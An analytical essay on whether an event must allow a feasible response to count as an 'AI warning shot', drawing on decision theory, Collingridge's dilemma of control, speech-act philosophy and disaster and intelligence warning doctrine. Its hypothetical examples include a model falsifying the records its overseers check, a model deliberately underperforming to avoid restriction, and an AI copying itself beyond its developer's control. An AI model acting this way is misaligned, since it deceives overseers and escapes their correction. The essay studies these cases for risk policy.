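# Actionability as a criterion for an AI warning shot

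## What is an AI warning shot, and why ask whether anyone can respond?

An AI warning shot is an event, short of the catastrophe itself, that gives evidence of a much larger danger from AI. That danger is usually existential risk, meaning human extinction or an irreversible loss of control over AI systems. Candidate warning shots range from a model that deceives its testers without causing harm to an accident that kills thousands. The idea matters in policy because many people expect such an event to prompt government action that argument has not. *Warning shots a theory*, a 2026 post in the newsletter *The Real AI*, reports that many people assume governments will do nothing about large-scale AI risk until a system goes rogue and causes serious damage, and that many have told the writer they hope for such an event.

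The phrase "warning shot" comes from soldiers and police. Steven Kelly, who co-wrote a report on loss of control over AI for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, says in IST's *Q&A* (2026) that a literal warning shot is often a last-ditch effort before escalation. The shooter wants the warning to work, and the person being warned can stop or turn round. An AI warning shot can happen without anyone intending it, and the people who notice it may be unable to stop.

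### How people use the term

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave an early definition in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (2020). He defined a warning shot as any event that leaves a substantial fraction of the relevant people, including governments and AI researchers, substantially more worried about existential risk from AI. By a substantial fraction he meant more than half of those who had been sceptical or dismissive. His example was a system about as smart as a very smart politician that escapes and tries to take over the world but gets no further than North Korea. A commenter objected that the definition sets a high bar, which even COVID-19 would probably miss as a warning about pandemics, and expected scattered smaller failures instead, such as AI employees that embezzle and assistants that threaten their users. Kokotajlo partly agreed, saying that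 a series of minor events that gradually convinces most sceptics would do just as well.

With or without that amendment, an event is a warning shot because it changes people's minds. One EA Forum user described such a change in *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, after OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Other writers require that a warning shot cause damage. The EA Forum's *Warning shot*, a reference entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by raising concern about later catastrophes. The entry uses "warning sign" for any event that raises concern, harmful or not, and "fire alarm" for a warning sign that makes it common knowledge that a technology poses an existential risk. It also notes that people sometimes treat all three terms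 as synonyms, and cites Kokotajlo as an example. AI Impacts, a research group whose wiki collects warning signs from the history of other technologies, also found that people use the terms inconsistently.

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern takes the opposite view. He holds that in a warning shot, by definition, "nothing bad happened that time"; if something bad had happened, people would call it a disaster. No event can meet both his definition and the one in the EA Forum entry.

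Gwern's more important remark is that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". He was writing about Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 threatened to kill users or report them to the police. Some readers took the transcripts as an early sign of AI systems that their makers cannot control, while others saw the same transcripts as a funny bug that was easy to patch. Gwern adds that a near miss often reassures people, because they conclude from the lack of harm that the danger was overblown. He compares this to plane crashes and industrial explosions, where investigations find a series of warnings that people ignored because nothing bad had immediately followed.

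Arithmetic shows why the remark is right. An event is evidence for a danger when it is more likely if the danger is real than if it is not, and the ratio of those two likelihoods determines how much an observer should change their odds. Suppose two people start with odds of 1 to 100 that AI developers are losing control of their systems. One thinks threats like Sydney's are twenty times more likely if developers are losing control than if they are not, so she should move to odds of 1 to 5. The other thinks any hastily launched chatbot would produce such threats whether or not developers are losing control. His ratio is 1, so his odds should stay the same. They disagree about the background theory, and the transcript cannot settle that disagreement.

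Gwern also calls the usual definition, that a warning shot is an event that changes minds, viciously circular. In effect, a sceptic who uses it promises to believe in a danger once something has made him believe in it. The objection applies to anyone who uses it as a reason to wait, since the definition doesn't specify in advance what would count as a warning. It is weaker against the definition by evidence, under which an event is a warning if it is much more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one. Such an event is a warning even if most people who hear of it misread it.

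### Where the response comes in

None of this mentions a remedy, but people often judge warnings by whether they come with one. When Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, claimed in September 2026 that AI could end humanity, Forlini (2026) objected in the *Fortune* article *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that he had failed to answer the most essential question, which was what anyone is supposed to do about it. Coxon offered testimony rather than an event, but people make the same complaint about events. The lack of a remedy doesn't make the claim less true or the danger smaller.

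Some definitions of a warning shot imply that people can respond. By the EA Forum's wording, a catastrophe that frightened everyone but left them with nothing useful to do would not be a warning shot, because it would not reduce existential risk. IST's researchers sort signs of lost control into five levels of severity, and they separate level 3 from level 4 by whether people can still reverse what is happening. People can intervene and correct course at level 3, but that ability may start to break down at level 4, for instance because the system is actively concealing what it does.

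*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence, describes a warning that every competitor may believe but none has reason to act on. A developer in the model compares the payoff from deploying first, L, with the payoff from following a rival, F. A disaster does the same harm, D, to leader and follower, so D cancels when L is set equal to F. A warning shot that raises everyone's estimate of D therefore does little to reduce the pressure to deploy first. It can even speed up the race if each developer rates its own odds above its rival's. The paper concludes that a warning shot works only if it is severe enough to make developers and their regulators adopt measures that change the payoffs, such as liability rules or windfall clauses (commitments to share very large profits). This result depends on two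 assumptions, that the winner takes nearly everything and that disaster hurts both sides equally. If a developer expected to bear more of the harm from a disaster it had caused, D would no longer cancel, and a warning would give it a reason to slow down.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* explicitly lists the response as a requirement. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that favours an international halt to frontier AI development, published the paper on 4 August 2026, and it also appeared on the forum LessWrong. It sets out eight criteria for a successful warning shot, meaning one that leads to effective action. The table pairs each criterion with a difficulty the team raises in its case studies.

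| Criterion | What has to hold | A difficulty in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible on present understanding | Attacks on infrastructure have happened repeatedly, but attackers may lack a motive for one severe enough to register |
| Timely | It comes before the window for an effective preventive response closes | A severe pandemic could absorb society's attention while AI development carries on |
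| Visceral | It makes an impression and people notice | The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid cut off about 230,000 people, but only for hours, and left little mark outside security circles |
| Sudden | The event, or its visible effects, fall within a short time | Military command systems have taken in AI step by step since 2017 |
| Unexpected | Observers had not already predicted it | Few people would be surprised by more AI-assisted hacking |
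| Attributed | People see AI as the cause | Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and AI's part in making a pathogen would be harder still to show |
| Backlash | It produces hostility to further AI development | A pandemic or a cyberattack can become an argument for more AI, as a defence |
| Response available | A well-formed, legitimate policy is ready, with well-placed advocates | The team does not grade this one |

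The team applies the list to five classes of event: AI-caused pandemics, three military uses of AI, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It gives each a coarse rating of pass, uncertain or fail. The team concludes that it is quite plausible no warning shot will generate an appropriate response, and that nobody should wait for one.

It leaves response availability out of the grades because that criterion is "largely agnostic to the properties of individual warning shots". This makes sense, since whether a draft treaty already exists doesn't depend on whether the event is a blackout or an epidemic. It adds that, in practice, turning a warning into policy may still depend on whether a response is available.

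The separation is not clean, though. Judging whether an event is timely requires knowing how long the response takes. A company can withdraw a model in an afternoon, while a treaty with inspectors takes years, so the same event may be early enough for one measure and far too late for the other. Events also differ in which measures fit them. A developer can cut off a culprit's access to a model that runs on its own servers, but if anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), nobody can recall the copies. Whether a response is available depends on both the event and circumstances outside it, so a grade for the event alone will miss some of what matters.

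### Being a warning, being actionable, being heeded

Much of the disagreement over the term comes from running together three questions that can have different answers.

Is the event a warning? That depends on whether it is good evidence of a larger danger.

A warning is actionable for a given actor at a given time if there is a known response that the actor has the means, authority and time to carry out. A response is any measure that would lower the danger: a technical fix that removes the cause of the behaviour, restraint (not training or deploying a system, or withdrawing it), containment, or preparation. Authority means the legal or contractual power to order the measure.

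Whether anyone acted is a historical question, and the answer can be "no" for reasons unrelated to the evidence or the remedies.

Most of MIRI's criteria (viscerality, suddenness, surprise, attribution and backlash) concern whether people will heed the event. Surprise also affects how much they learn from it, while timeliness and response availability concern whether they could act. The team says explicitly that AI need not have been responsible, as long as people believe it was. An accident wrongly blamed on AI could therefore meet the attribution criterion and provoke a strong reaction without being evidence of danger from AI.

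The answers also differ in real cases. COVID-19 was a warning about worse pandemics, and MIRI lists measures that societies could have taken in response: stockpiling protective equipment, planning vaccine distribution, monitoring wastewater, and cleaning the air in buildings. They have done surprisingly little of this. By the definition above, the warning was actionable, at least for rich governments, but they mostly did not heed it. Their inaction does not show that there was no warning or no remedy.

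Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, makes a similar move in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. She argues that a disaster becomes a warning shot only if people already have a picture of what it would mean and what to do about it. She imagines an AI system in charge of intensive-care machines that kills several thousand patients after deciding that this would minimise cost and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a firmware update, and by the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on. This is a persuasive account of how a society fails to heed a warning, but the deaths are strong evidence of a dangerous system from the start, whatever the first news reports say. An investigator who worked out the cause on the second day would have had her warning then. Teaching people the danger and the response beforehand, as Elmore advises,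 would have helped them see sooner what had happened, but it would not have changed what the event showed.

A society can also respond in the wrong way. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. The AI companies reply that the real risk was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view of the danger, this response would make things worse.

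Under the actionability criterion, an event counts as an AI warning shot only if, when it happens, some actor already has a known and feasible response to the danger it reveals.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a software company reads the logs of a model deployed a month ago and finds that it has been rewriting the records its overseers check. Nobody knows why it does this or how to train it to stop. In one version of the case, the model runs only on the company's own servers, the previous model is ready to take over, and the head of security has written authority to withdraw any system within the hour. She withdraws it, and although the cause is still unexplained, that model can do no more harm. In the other version, the logs are identical, but the company published the weights on release day. Thousands of copies now run on machines it does not own, no contract or law lets anyone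 recall them, and nobody has prepared a defence. The engineer learns the same fact in both versions and should raise her estimate of the danger by the same amount. Under the actionability criterion, the discovery is a warning shot only in the first version, where someone can withdraw the model. The criterion has no name for the discovery in the second.

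## What counts as an available response, and what is a warning worth without one?

The engineer who caught her company's model rewriting its records could act in one version of the story but not in the other, where she faced several different obstacles. A lawyer might have helped with one and a programmer with another, so the idea of an available response needs to be broken into parts.

### What the actor needs

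An actionable warning has to pass four tests: a known measure, the means, the authority and enough time.

The measure has to lower the danger that the warning points to. Suppose a model has helped a stranger design a pathogen. Its developer can start checking customers' identities, which will keep some strangers away. But if the logs also show the model hiding its actions from its overseers, identity checks do nothing about the hiding. The measure doesn't have to explain the behaviour. The engineer, for example, withdrew her model without learning why it falsified the records. "Known" also has to mean known to whoever would use the measure. A defence described only in an unread dissertation is no help to a minister until someone tells her about it.

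An actor's means are its staff, money, equipment and physical access. An actor can have the means to respond without the authority, or the reverse. For example, a cloud company may be technically able to switch off a customer's model but have no contractual right to. A regulator may have the right to order a recall but no way to find the machines.

These tests deliberately exclude willingness to act. If willingness counted, a minister who had a drafted order on his desk but preferred to wait could later say that the warning had not been actionable because he had been unwilling to act on it. Under the actionability criterion, it would then not have been a warning at all. The same reasoning would rule out every warning that officials chose to ignore, so nobody could accuse them of ignoring one. A useful vocabulary has to be able to describe cases like the aftermath of COVID-19, when most rich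 governments did little to prepare for a worse pandemic.

The line between "won't" and "can't" is harder to draw for groups than for individuals. When a parliament refuses to pass a law on AI, the parliament is unwilling to act, but the regulator waiting for that law lacks the authority to. A developer's claim that it cannot stop because its rivals would carry on is harder to classify. It may mean that stopping would lose it customers, which makes it unwilling, or that stopping would not reduce the danger, because a rival would release an equally dangerous model a few weeks later. If the second is true, one developer stopping alone would not work, and any real response would have to come from an actor that can stop all of them.

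A measure's harm and expense also make it harder to judge whether it is available. They mostly bear on whether to use the measure, not whether it exists. But a government that could stop a spreading AI system only by cutting its country off from the internet has a response only in a weak sense, and no principle determines when a measure goes from too harmful or expensive to be worth using to more than a government can bear.

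### Available to whom, and how far

In another invented example, a developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives deliberately bad answers whenever it infers that good ones would lead the testers to restrict it. The developer can decide by the evening not to release it. The same finding is not actionable for the government, because nobody has told it. If the developer publishes the result, what officials can do about it depends on the powers the legislature has given them. Members of the public can write letters, refuse to buy the product, or vote, but these responses are the slowest, and the next election may be three years off. In other cases, the public can take measures that no one else can take for it, such as wearing masks in an epidemic.

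Whether a warning was actionable depends on whose actions are meant. Someone who complains that a warning gave "us" nothing to do may have had no response available himself, but the company that saw the warning first may have had one.

Each test can also be met to a greater or lesser degree. A measure may remove most of the danger or only a little of it, and it may be well rehearsed or only a proposal that experts think would probably work. Whether there is enough time is also a matter of degree, because nobody knows exactly how much there is.

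### Whether there is still time

The response window is the time between a warning and the last point at which a response could still avert the catastrophe. A warning is actionable only if an actor can decide on a response and carry it out within that window.

The point of no return can come long before any catastrophe. An AI system that had copied itself onto thousands of machines around the world might harm nobody for a year, and people might be content throughout, although they could no longer get rid of it. The time available to respond depends on unsettled questions, such as whether people could still hunt down the copies once an AI has copied itself outside its developer's control, and whether anyone could shut down the internet if necessary. It also matters whether a society needs a day, a month or a year to react.

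Suppose that in month 0 a developer finds that its newest model has copied itself to a rented server. The developer's rivals, all in the same country, are some months behind. By month 14, several companies' models will have spread so widely that no one can remove them, and the first mass harm will come in month 30. The response window is 14 months, followed by another 16 months in which nothing looks wrong.

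| Response | Months to decide | Months to carry out | Has to begin before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer withdraws its model | 0.5 | 0.5 | Month 13 |
| A national law halts the training of similar models | 8 | 3 | Month 3 |
| The same law, with the bill drafted beforehand | 2 | 3 | Month 9 |
| A treaty with inspectors | 18 | 12 | 16 months before the warning |

The developer has plenty of time to withdraw its model, but that would do too little because rivals' models would still be coming. The legislature could deal with all of them, but its law takes eleven months to pass and enforce, and the window closes in month 14. The warning therefore stops being actionable for the legislature in month 3. A parliament that spent the first spring waiting for a second incident would lose its chance while the danger still seemed remote. If a bill were already drafted, the legislature could wait until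 month 9. A treaty would take longer than the whole window, so work on it would have to start before the warning.

In reality, nobody would know that the point of no return was month 14. Suppose officials think it is equally likely to fall at any time between month 6 and month 26. If they start work on a law immediately, it takes effect in month 11 and has a 75% chance of being in time. If they start in month 5, it takes effect in month 16 and the chance falls to 50%. The warning remains actionable throughout, but becomes less so each month.

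The event itself can also shorten the time available. In *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, MIRI's team thinks a severe pandemic could quickly carry people past a point of no return, even if they would normally have reacted in time. In the timeline above, a parliament busy with mass illness might take 14 months to pass the law instead of eight, and the law would arrive three months late.

More convincing warnings therefore tend to come later. A sceptic who will believe in the danger only when an AI has seized a data centre may be asking for evidence that can arrive only when it is too late to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares take this furthest, arguing in their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that humanity has essentially lost once a rogue superintelligence exists, so any warning has to come from a much weaker system. People can then blame the accident on that system's weakness. If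 a terrorist got help by tricking the model, for example, the company can reply that a smarter model would have seen through the trick. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about superintelligence, the same difficulty arises whenever early systems differ much from the later ones that people have reason to fear.

### What a signal is worth

Decision theorists can put a value on news, and that value depends on what the person who receives it can do. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, worked this out in a 1966 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He was objecting to the habit of applying the mathematical theory of communication to every problem that involved information. In that theory, the amount of information in a message depends only on its probability, so if losing all your money on the stock market and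 having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same amount. Howard argued that a theory that leaves out consequences cannot be used to measure how much an uncertainty matters.

Howard's example is a firm bidding for a contract. The firm doesn't know what the work will cost it (anything from 0 to 1, all values equally likely) or what the lowest rival bid will be (anything from 0 to 2, all values equally likely). Its best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then imagines a clairvoyant who offers to reveal one of the unknowns. Knowing its own cost would raise the firm's expected profit by 1/96. Knowing the rival bid would raise it by 27/96, although the range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide. A firm that knows the rival bid can decide whether it gets the contract, by bidding just below or staying out, while a firm that knows only its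 own cost still has to guess whether it will win. Howard treats these gains as upper limits on the value of real information, so no study of costs could be worth more than 1/96 to this firm.

The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the steps. Someone has to choose one of several acts, and can first make a free observation. For each act and each possible observation, multiply the probability of the observation by the expected benefit of the act given that observation. A person who doesn't look has to settle on one act for all the observations, so the best she can do is the largest total that any single act achieves:

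max over acts [ sum over observations ]

A person who looks first can pick the best act for each observation separately:

sum over observations [ max over acts ]

A coherent person's expected benefit from choosing after a free observation is never smaller than from choosing before it, because the sum of the largest values is at least as large as the largest sum. The two are equal if the same act is best whatever she observes, and the observation is then worth nothing to her choice.

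Torsell's main purpose is to show that Janina Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician, came close to this argument in 1931. One of her examples is a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures that need fine weather. A forecast would help him decide, but if he had already promised to go whatever the weather, it would be of no use in deciding whether to travel.

The same reasoning applies to a warning about AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and a real danger will do 100 units of harm. With no response, the expected loss is 10 units. A signal fires in 80% of the dangerous cases and, falsely, in 10% of the safe ones, so it fires with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. When it fires, the probability of danger rises from 10% to 0.08 / 0.17, or about 47%. When it does not fire, the probability falls to 0.02 / 0.83, or about 2.4%. The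 signal's value depends on which responses are available.

Suppose a remedy costs 5 and cuts the loss by 60%, from 100 to 40. Without the signal, buying the remedy is better than doing nothing, because the expected total is 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 9 rather than 10. With the signal, the decision-maker buys the remedy only when the signal fires, which happens in 17% of cases, so she spends 0.85 on average. She loses 40 in the 8% of cases where the danger is real and signalled, which adds 3.2, and 100 in the 2% where it is real but not signalled, which adds 2. The total is 6.05, so the signal is worth 9 − 6.05 = 2.95.

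The table gives the same calculation for a research programme, which costs 2 units and cuts the loss by 10% on average, and for keeping the system off the market, which gives up 30 units of benefit and cuts the loss by 90%. It also shows how probable the danger must be before each measure is worth using.

| Response available | Cost | Cut in loss | Worth using above | Expected total without the signal | Expected total with it | Value of the signal |
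|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy | 5 | 60% | 8.3% | 9.00 | 6.05 | 2.95 |
| Restraint | 30 | 90% | 33% | 10.00 | 7.90 | 2.10 |
| Research programme | 2 | 10% | 20% | 10.00 | 9.54 | 0.46 |
| None | – | – | – | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |

The signal is as informative in the bottom row as in the others, since it still raises the probability of danger to 47%. But there are no alternative responses to choose between, so the warning has no value for the decision.

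At a prior probability of 10%, the remedy is already worth buying, so the alarm doesn't prompt anyone to do anything new. The signal's value of 2.95 in the remedy's row comes from the 83% of cases where no alarm sounds. Danger is then unlikely enough that the decision-maker can skip the remedy and save 5 units. The alarm itself triggers the response only for research and restraint. More than half of the alarms (9 in 17) are false, but it is still right to act on every one.

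A signal and a remedy are worth more together than apart. The remedy alone lowers the expected total by 1 and the signal alone doesn't lower it, but together they lower it by 3.95. Having a remedy prepared is therefore worth almost four times as much to a society that can reliably spot trouble as to one that can't. Similarly, learning both of the unknowns facing Howard's firm is worth 29/96, while the values of learning each one separately add up to 28/96.

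Warnings that allow no response at all belong in the bottom row, and they are rare. Preparing, doing research and holding back also count as responses, and a warning can affect any of these choices even when no one knows how to repair the system. The photographer who has promised to travel can't stay at home because of the forecast, but he can pack a waterproof cover for the camera. The engineer whose company published the weights can't recall them, but she can advise other firms against publishing similar ones and ask for funding to study the fault. People who say nothing can be done about a warning usually mean that there is no technical fix, or nothing that would do much good.

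They may still have a point. A weak response gives a signal value only if the evidence is strong enough to justify the cost of responding. If the research programme cost 5 instead of 2, it would not be worth starting even at a 47% probability of danger, so the signal would again be worth nothing. Even at a cost of 2, the signal is worth only 0.46, which is small compared with the danger's expected loss of 10.

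The calculation so far assumes that a response begun after the signal always arrives in time. Suppose instead that the decision-maker can buy the remedy today, certain to be in time, or wait for the signal and then have a probability *q* of being in time. Buying today costs 9 in expectation, and waiting costs 10.85 − 4.8*q*. At the 75% from the timeline, waiting costs 7.25 and is the better plan. At 50%, after the five-month delay, waiting costs 8.45 and is still slightly better. Below about 39%, she should not wait for a warning. The figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to the common hope that a warning shot will come and governments will then act, which is reasonable only if a response that starts at the warning has a fair chance of finishing in time.

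Good's theorem assumes that making an observation has no downside, but a warning shot may be an accident that kills people, and those deaths have to be weighed against the value of the information. A laboratory test that gave the same information would be far better. The theorem also assumes a single decision-maker whose observation does not alter the thing observed, so it does not cover rival developers who all receive the same warning and react to one another.

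Good also assumed that the decision-maker has exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that his result does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, given plausible rules for how they should decide. Many people's beliefs about AI catastrophe are imprecise. Someone who will say only that the probability lies between 1% and 30% has no single figure to put into the table, and the remedy is worth adopting at one end of that range but not at the other. This is a reason to distrust the table's figures to two decimal places, but it remains true that news cannot improve a decision when only one option is available.

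### When control is easiest

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the technology policy scholar David Collingridge described why warnings often come when it is hard to respond. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains his two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. People must know that the technology has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. Collingridge's "dilemma of control" is that these conditions tend to hold at different times. Evgeny Morozov quotes him in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

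Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but by then the car was very hard to change. Much of the difficulty is that changing an established technology means changing many others that have grown up around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, adds that the difficulty is also political, because groups with an interest in a technology gather round it and resist controls.

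In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling recover some less familiar parts of Collingridge's argument. Competition can narrow the options, because rivals who all take one path for granted compete to go faster along it and stop looking at others. Forecasts can also entrench a technology. Energy planners who fear a shortage build more power stations than they expect to need, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand then rises as forecast. Collingridge was also wary of relying on a few experts. In the 1930s, the findings of Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment, led to an erroneous limit for safe exposure. A society that relies on so few experts can lack a warning because those experts are mistaken.

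With the invented figures, the ambiguous early signal leaves a 75% chance of responding in time and brings the expected total down to 7.25. A later signal that fires in every dangerous case and never falsely brings it to 10.5 − 6*q*, where *q* is again the chance that the response is in time. If *q* has fallen to 50%, the total is 7.5, so the early signal is better. The later signal is better only if *q* is still above 54%.

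Collingridge advised people to prefer "corrigible" decisions, meaning those where a mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply and does little damage before it is corrected. Corrigible choices shorten the time needed to decide on a response and carry it out, so a warning stays actionable for longer. He was suspicious of projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. A company that runs its model on its own servers and keeps the previous model ready to take over has made a corrigible choice, unlike a company that publishes the weights.

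Croy thinks the advice is more demanding than Collingridge allowed, because monitoring and reversibility take money and time, and someone has to decide how much of each is worth having. If early prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge said, nobody can make that decision sensibly. In 1908 no one could have worked out how much to spend on monitoring air pollution, because no one had thought of it. Croy adds that people with an urgent goal, such as a cure for AIDS, can reasonably accept less flexibility in return for speed. He resolves the problem by denying that ignorance is total. Forecasts improve gradually, and someone planning for the electric car in 1990 knew far more about its likely effects than anyone knew about the petrol car in 1908. While knowledge is still poor, he would pursue several paths at once and keep some of them easy to reverse.

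Croy's objection is a good one against preserving reversibility whatever we give up for it. But AI differs from the car in 1908, because people have already named the danger and disagree about how likely it is. They can therefore ask Croy's question about how much to give up for reversibility, even if they answer it differently. Someone who puts the danger at 10% has a reason to accept the drawbacks of keeping a model on servers where its developer can switch it off, while someone who puts it at one in a million may prefer to publish the weights and let outside researchers use them freely.

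## Must a warning be actionable to be a warning at all?

On the strict view, a signal is not a warning to someone who has no choice to make, because it is worth nothing to them. This implies that the engineer whose company published its model's weights never received a warning. The disagreement is partly about a word, but people rely on the word. They sympathize with a company that "had no warning" of an accident, and those who expect "warning shots" before a catastrophe usually expect time to act on them.

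### The case for the strict view

People give warnings to prevent harm. A council puts up a "thin ice" sign to keep skaters off the pond. If the sign were at the bottom of the pond, where skaters could read it only after falling in, nobody would say the council had warned them.

Telling people "you were warned" also reproaches them, which is fair only if they could have done something. If a pilot tells his passengers that the engines have failed and the plane is about to hit a mountain, it would be bizarre to tell a passenger's widow afterwards that her husband had been warned.

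The most serious argument for requiring actionability is that a looser definition can give false comfort. Suppose an official counts every alarming AI incident as a warning shot and expects dozens of them before any catastrophe. She may conclude that there will be dozens of chances to stop it. If nobody can do anything after most of these incidents, she is much less safe than she thinks. A strict definition would count only the incidents that give people a chance to act, which is what she already takes the term to mean.

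The argument from purpose is weaker than it looks. A smoke alarm in a house with bricked-up doors is still a smoke alarm, because its purpose comes from what smoke alarms are for, even if this one can't help anyone escape. And nobody designs an AI accident to prevent harm, so the argument applies only to the messages people send about accidents. The argument from blame proves too much, because "I told you so" is just as much a reproach, yet nobody infers that you can tell people only things they can act on. The argument from false comfort is a reason to change the word's meaning, not evidence of what it means now, and it has to be weighed against the disadvantages of the change.

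### Telling someone and telling someone to do something

The philosopher J. L. Austin grouped "warn" with "order", "veto" and "appoint" as verbs a speaker uses to decide for or against a course of action, or to advocate one. This fits the strict view that a warning must be actionable, since it makes little sense to advocate a course of action to someone who cannot act.

The American philosopher John Searle disagreed. In *Speech Acts* (1969), he held that a speaker who warns someone commits to the claim that some future event or state is not in the hearer's interest. He thought warning was more like advising than requesting, and that it need not be an attempt to get the hearer to take evasive action.

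Searle later explained the difference in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list while a detective follows him, writing down everything he takes. The two lists end up identical, but the shopper was supposed to make his purchases fit his list, and the detective was supposed to make his list fit the purchases. If both lists say "bacon" and the man bought pork chops, the detective can fix his mistake by correcting his list, but changing the shopping list wouldn't fix the shopper's.

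Searle noticed that people use "warn" both to make statements and to tell people what to do. "I warn you that the bull is about to charge" is a statement, and it is mistaken if the bull stands still. "I warn you to stay away from my wife" is a directive. If the other man keeps visiting her, he has defied the speaker, but the speaker was not mistaken. Searle concluded that a warning may tell someone that something is the case, tell him to do something about it, or do both.

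On this account, telling a walker trapped in a field with a broken ankle that the bull is coming is still a warning, though there may be no good reason to say it and it may be unkind. The engineer's report that the model is falsifying its records is a warning of the same type, and it is true or false regardless of what the company can do about it.

The literal warning shot is a harder case. A sentry who fires over a lorry means something like "stop, or the next one is for you". According to the chapter *Threats, Warnings, and Assertions*, unconditional warnings generally have the point of an assertion, but conditional warnings and threats are best explained as combinations of several speech acts. The sentry's shot is partly an order, and an order presupposes that someone can obey it. This is the best linguistic evidence for the strict view, and it may be why the phrase "warning shot" leads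 people to expect a chance to stop. But if the lorry's brakes had failed, a witness would still naturally report that the sentry fired a warning shot and the driver couldn't stop, and nobody would correct her by saying there had been no warning shot.

None of this applies directly to a blackout or a page of logs, because neither performs speech acts. People call an event a warning in the same sense that a doctor calls chest pain a warning of heart disease. The doctor means that the pain indicates disease, and would call it a warning even if the patient were a week's walk from a hospital. The strict view is therefore a proposal to change how people use the word. Its defenders can accept that and still argue that the change would help, so it is worth looking at fields where people have had to define warnings for practical use.

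### Disaster warnings and the capacity to respond

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), in *Early warning system*, defines the term as an integrated system that enables people, governments and businesses to act in time to reduce the risk from a hazard. Such a system may have four elements: knowledge of the risks; detection, monitoring and forecasting of hazards; warnings from an official source; and preparedness at all levels to respond. If one element fails, the whole system may fail.

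UNDRR's definition of an early warning system includes the capacity to respond, but it lists preparedness separately from the warnings and describes it as preparedness to respond to "the warnings received". The definition therefore doesn't support the strict view that a warning must be actionable.

Suppose forecasters see a cyclone heading for a low-lying island, and everyone there hears about it on the radio two days ahead. The island has no shelters and few boats, and many people drown. In UNDRR's terms, forecasting and communication worked and preparedness failed, so an inquiry would recommend shelters and boats. If the lack of shelters meant there had been no warning, the inquiry would have to say so, and a reader of its summary might spend the money on better radar instead.

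UNDRR says official warnings should be authoritative, timely, accurate and actionable. These are standards for a good warning. Forecasters who announce a cyclone that never arrives have issued an inaccurate warning, but they have still issued one. Likewise, a warning that people can't use is still a warning, though a poor one.

"Actionable" can also describe how a warning is worded, separately from whether the people who hear it are able to act. A bulletin that gives only a storm's central pressure is useless to most islanders, while one that names the streets likely to flood is useful to anyone who can leave. Forecasters can quickly improve their wording, but they can't build a shelter. Similarly, an AI company can publish a clear account of a dangerous fault, and its readers may still have no way to act on it.

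### What intelligence officers mean by a warning

Intelligence services have argued about definitions of warning for decades, because they expect blame when a government is surprised. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, surveyed the published literature for the US National Intelligence University and consulted current practitioners. He found little agreement. In some definitions, warning is a body of measures for avoiding surprise, and in others it is a message. One academic definition he quotes describes a warning only as an act of communication intended to make someone aware of an impending threat to something of value, without mentioning a response.

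Proctor's own position is closer to the strict view. He argues that warning requires someone to communicate the threat to "a decisionmaker with the authority to act". In this sense, an analyst who files a correct assessment has not warned anyone if no such person reads it. Proctor defines warning in three ways, as a mission, a communication and a mindset, and this requirement applies to warning as a communication.

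This is still a weaker requirement than the actionability criterion. Proctor wants the recipient to have authority and enough time to make a decision, but he does not require a known measure. He includes planning and allocating resources among the responses that a warning should make possible, and adds that some responses involve developing a new project, plan or capability. A minister who hears of a danger that nobody yet knows how to reduce can order people to start work on it, so for Proctor he has received a warning.

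Proctor also found disagreement over what a warning must bring about. Much of the older literature, written with a Soviet attack in mind, held that a warning must prompt an action. Most of the practitioners he consulted said it must prompt a decision, which may be to do nothing. They had a professional reason, since American intelligence officers are supposed to stay out of policy, and an officer whose warning succeeds only if the president acts is close to lobbying. Proctor sides with the practitioners and adds that a particular action may sometimes be politically or tactically impossible.

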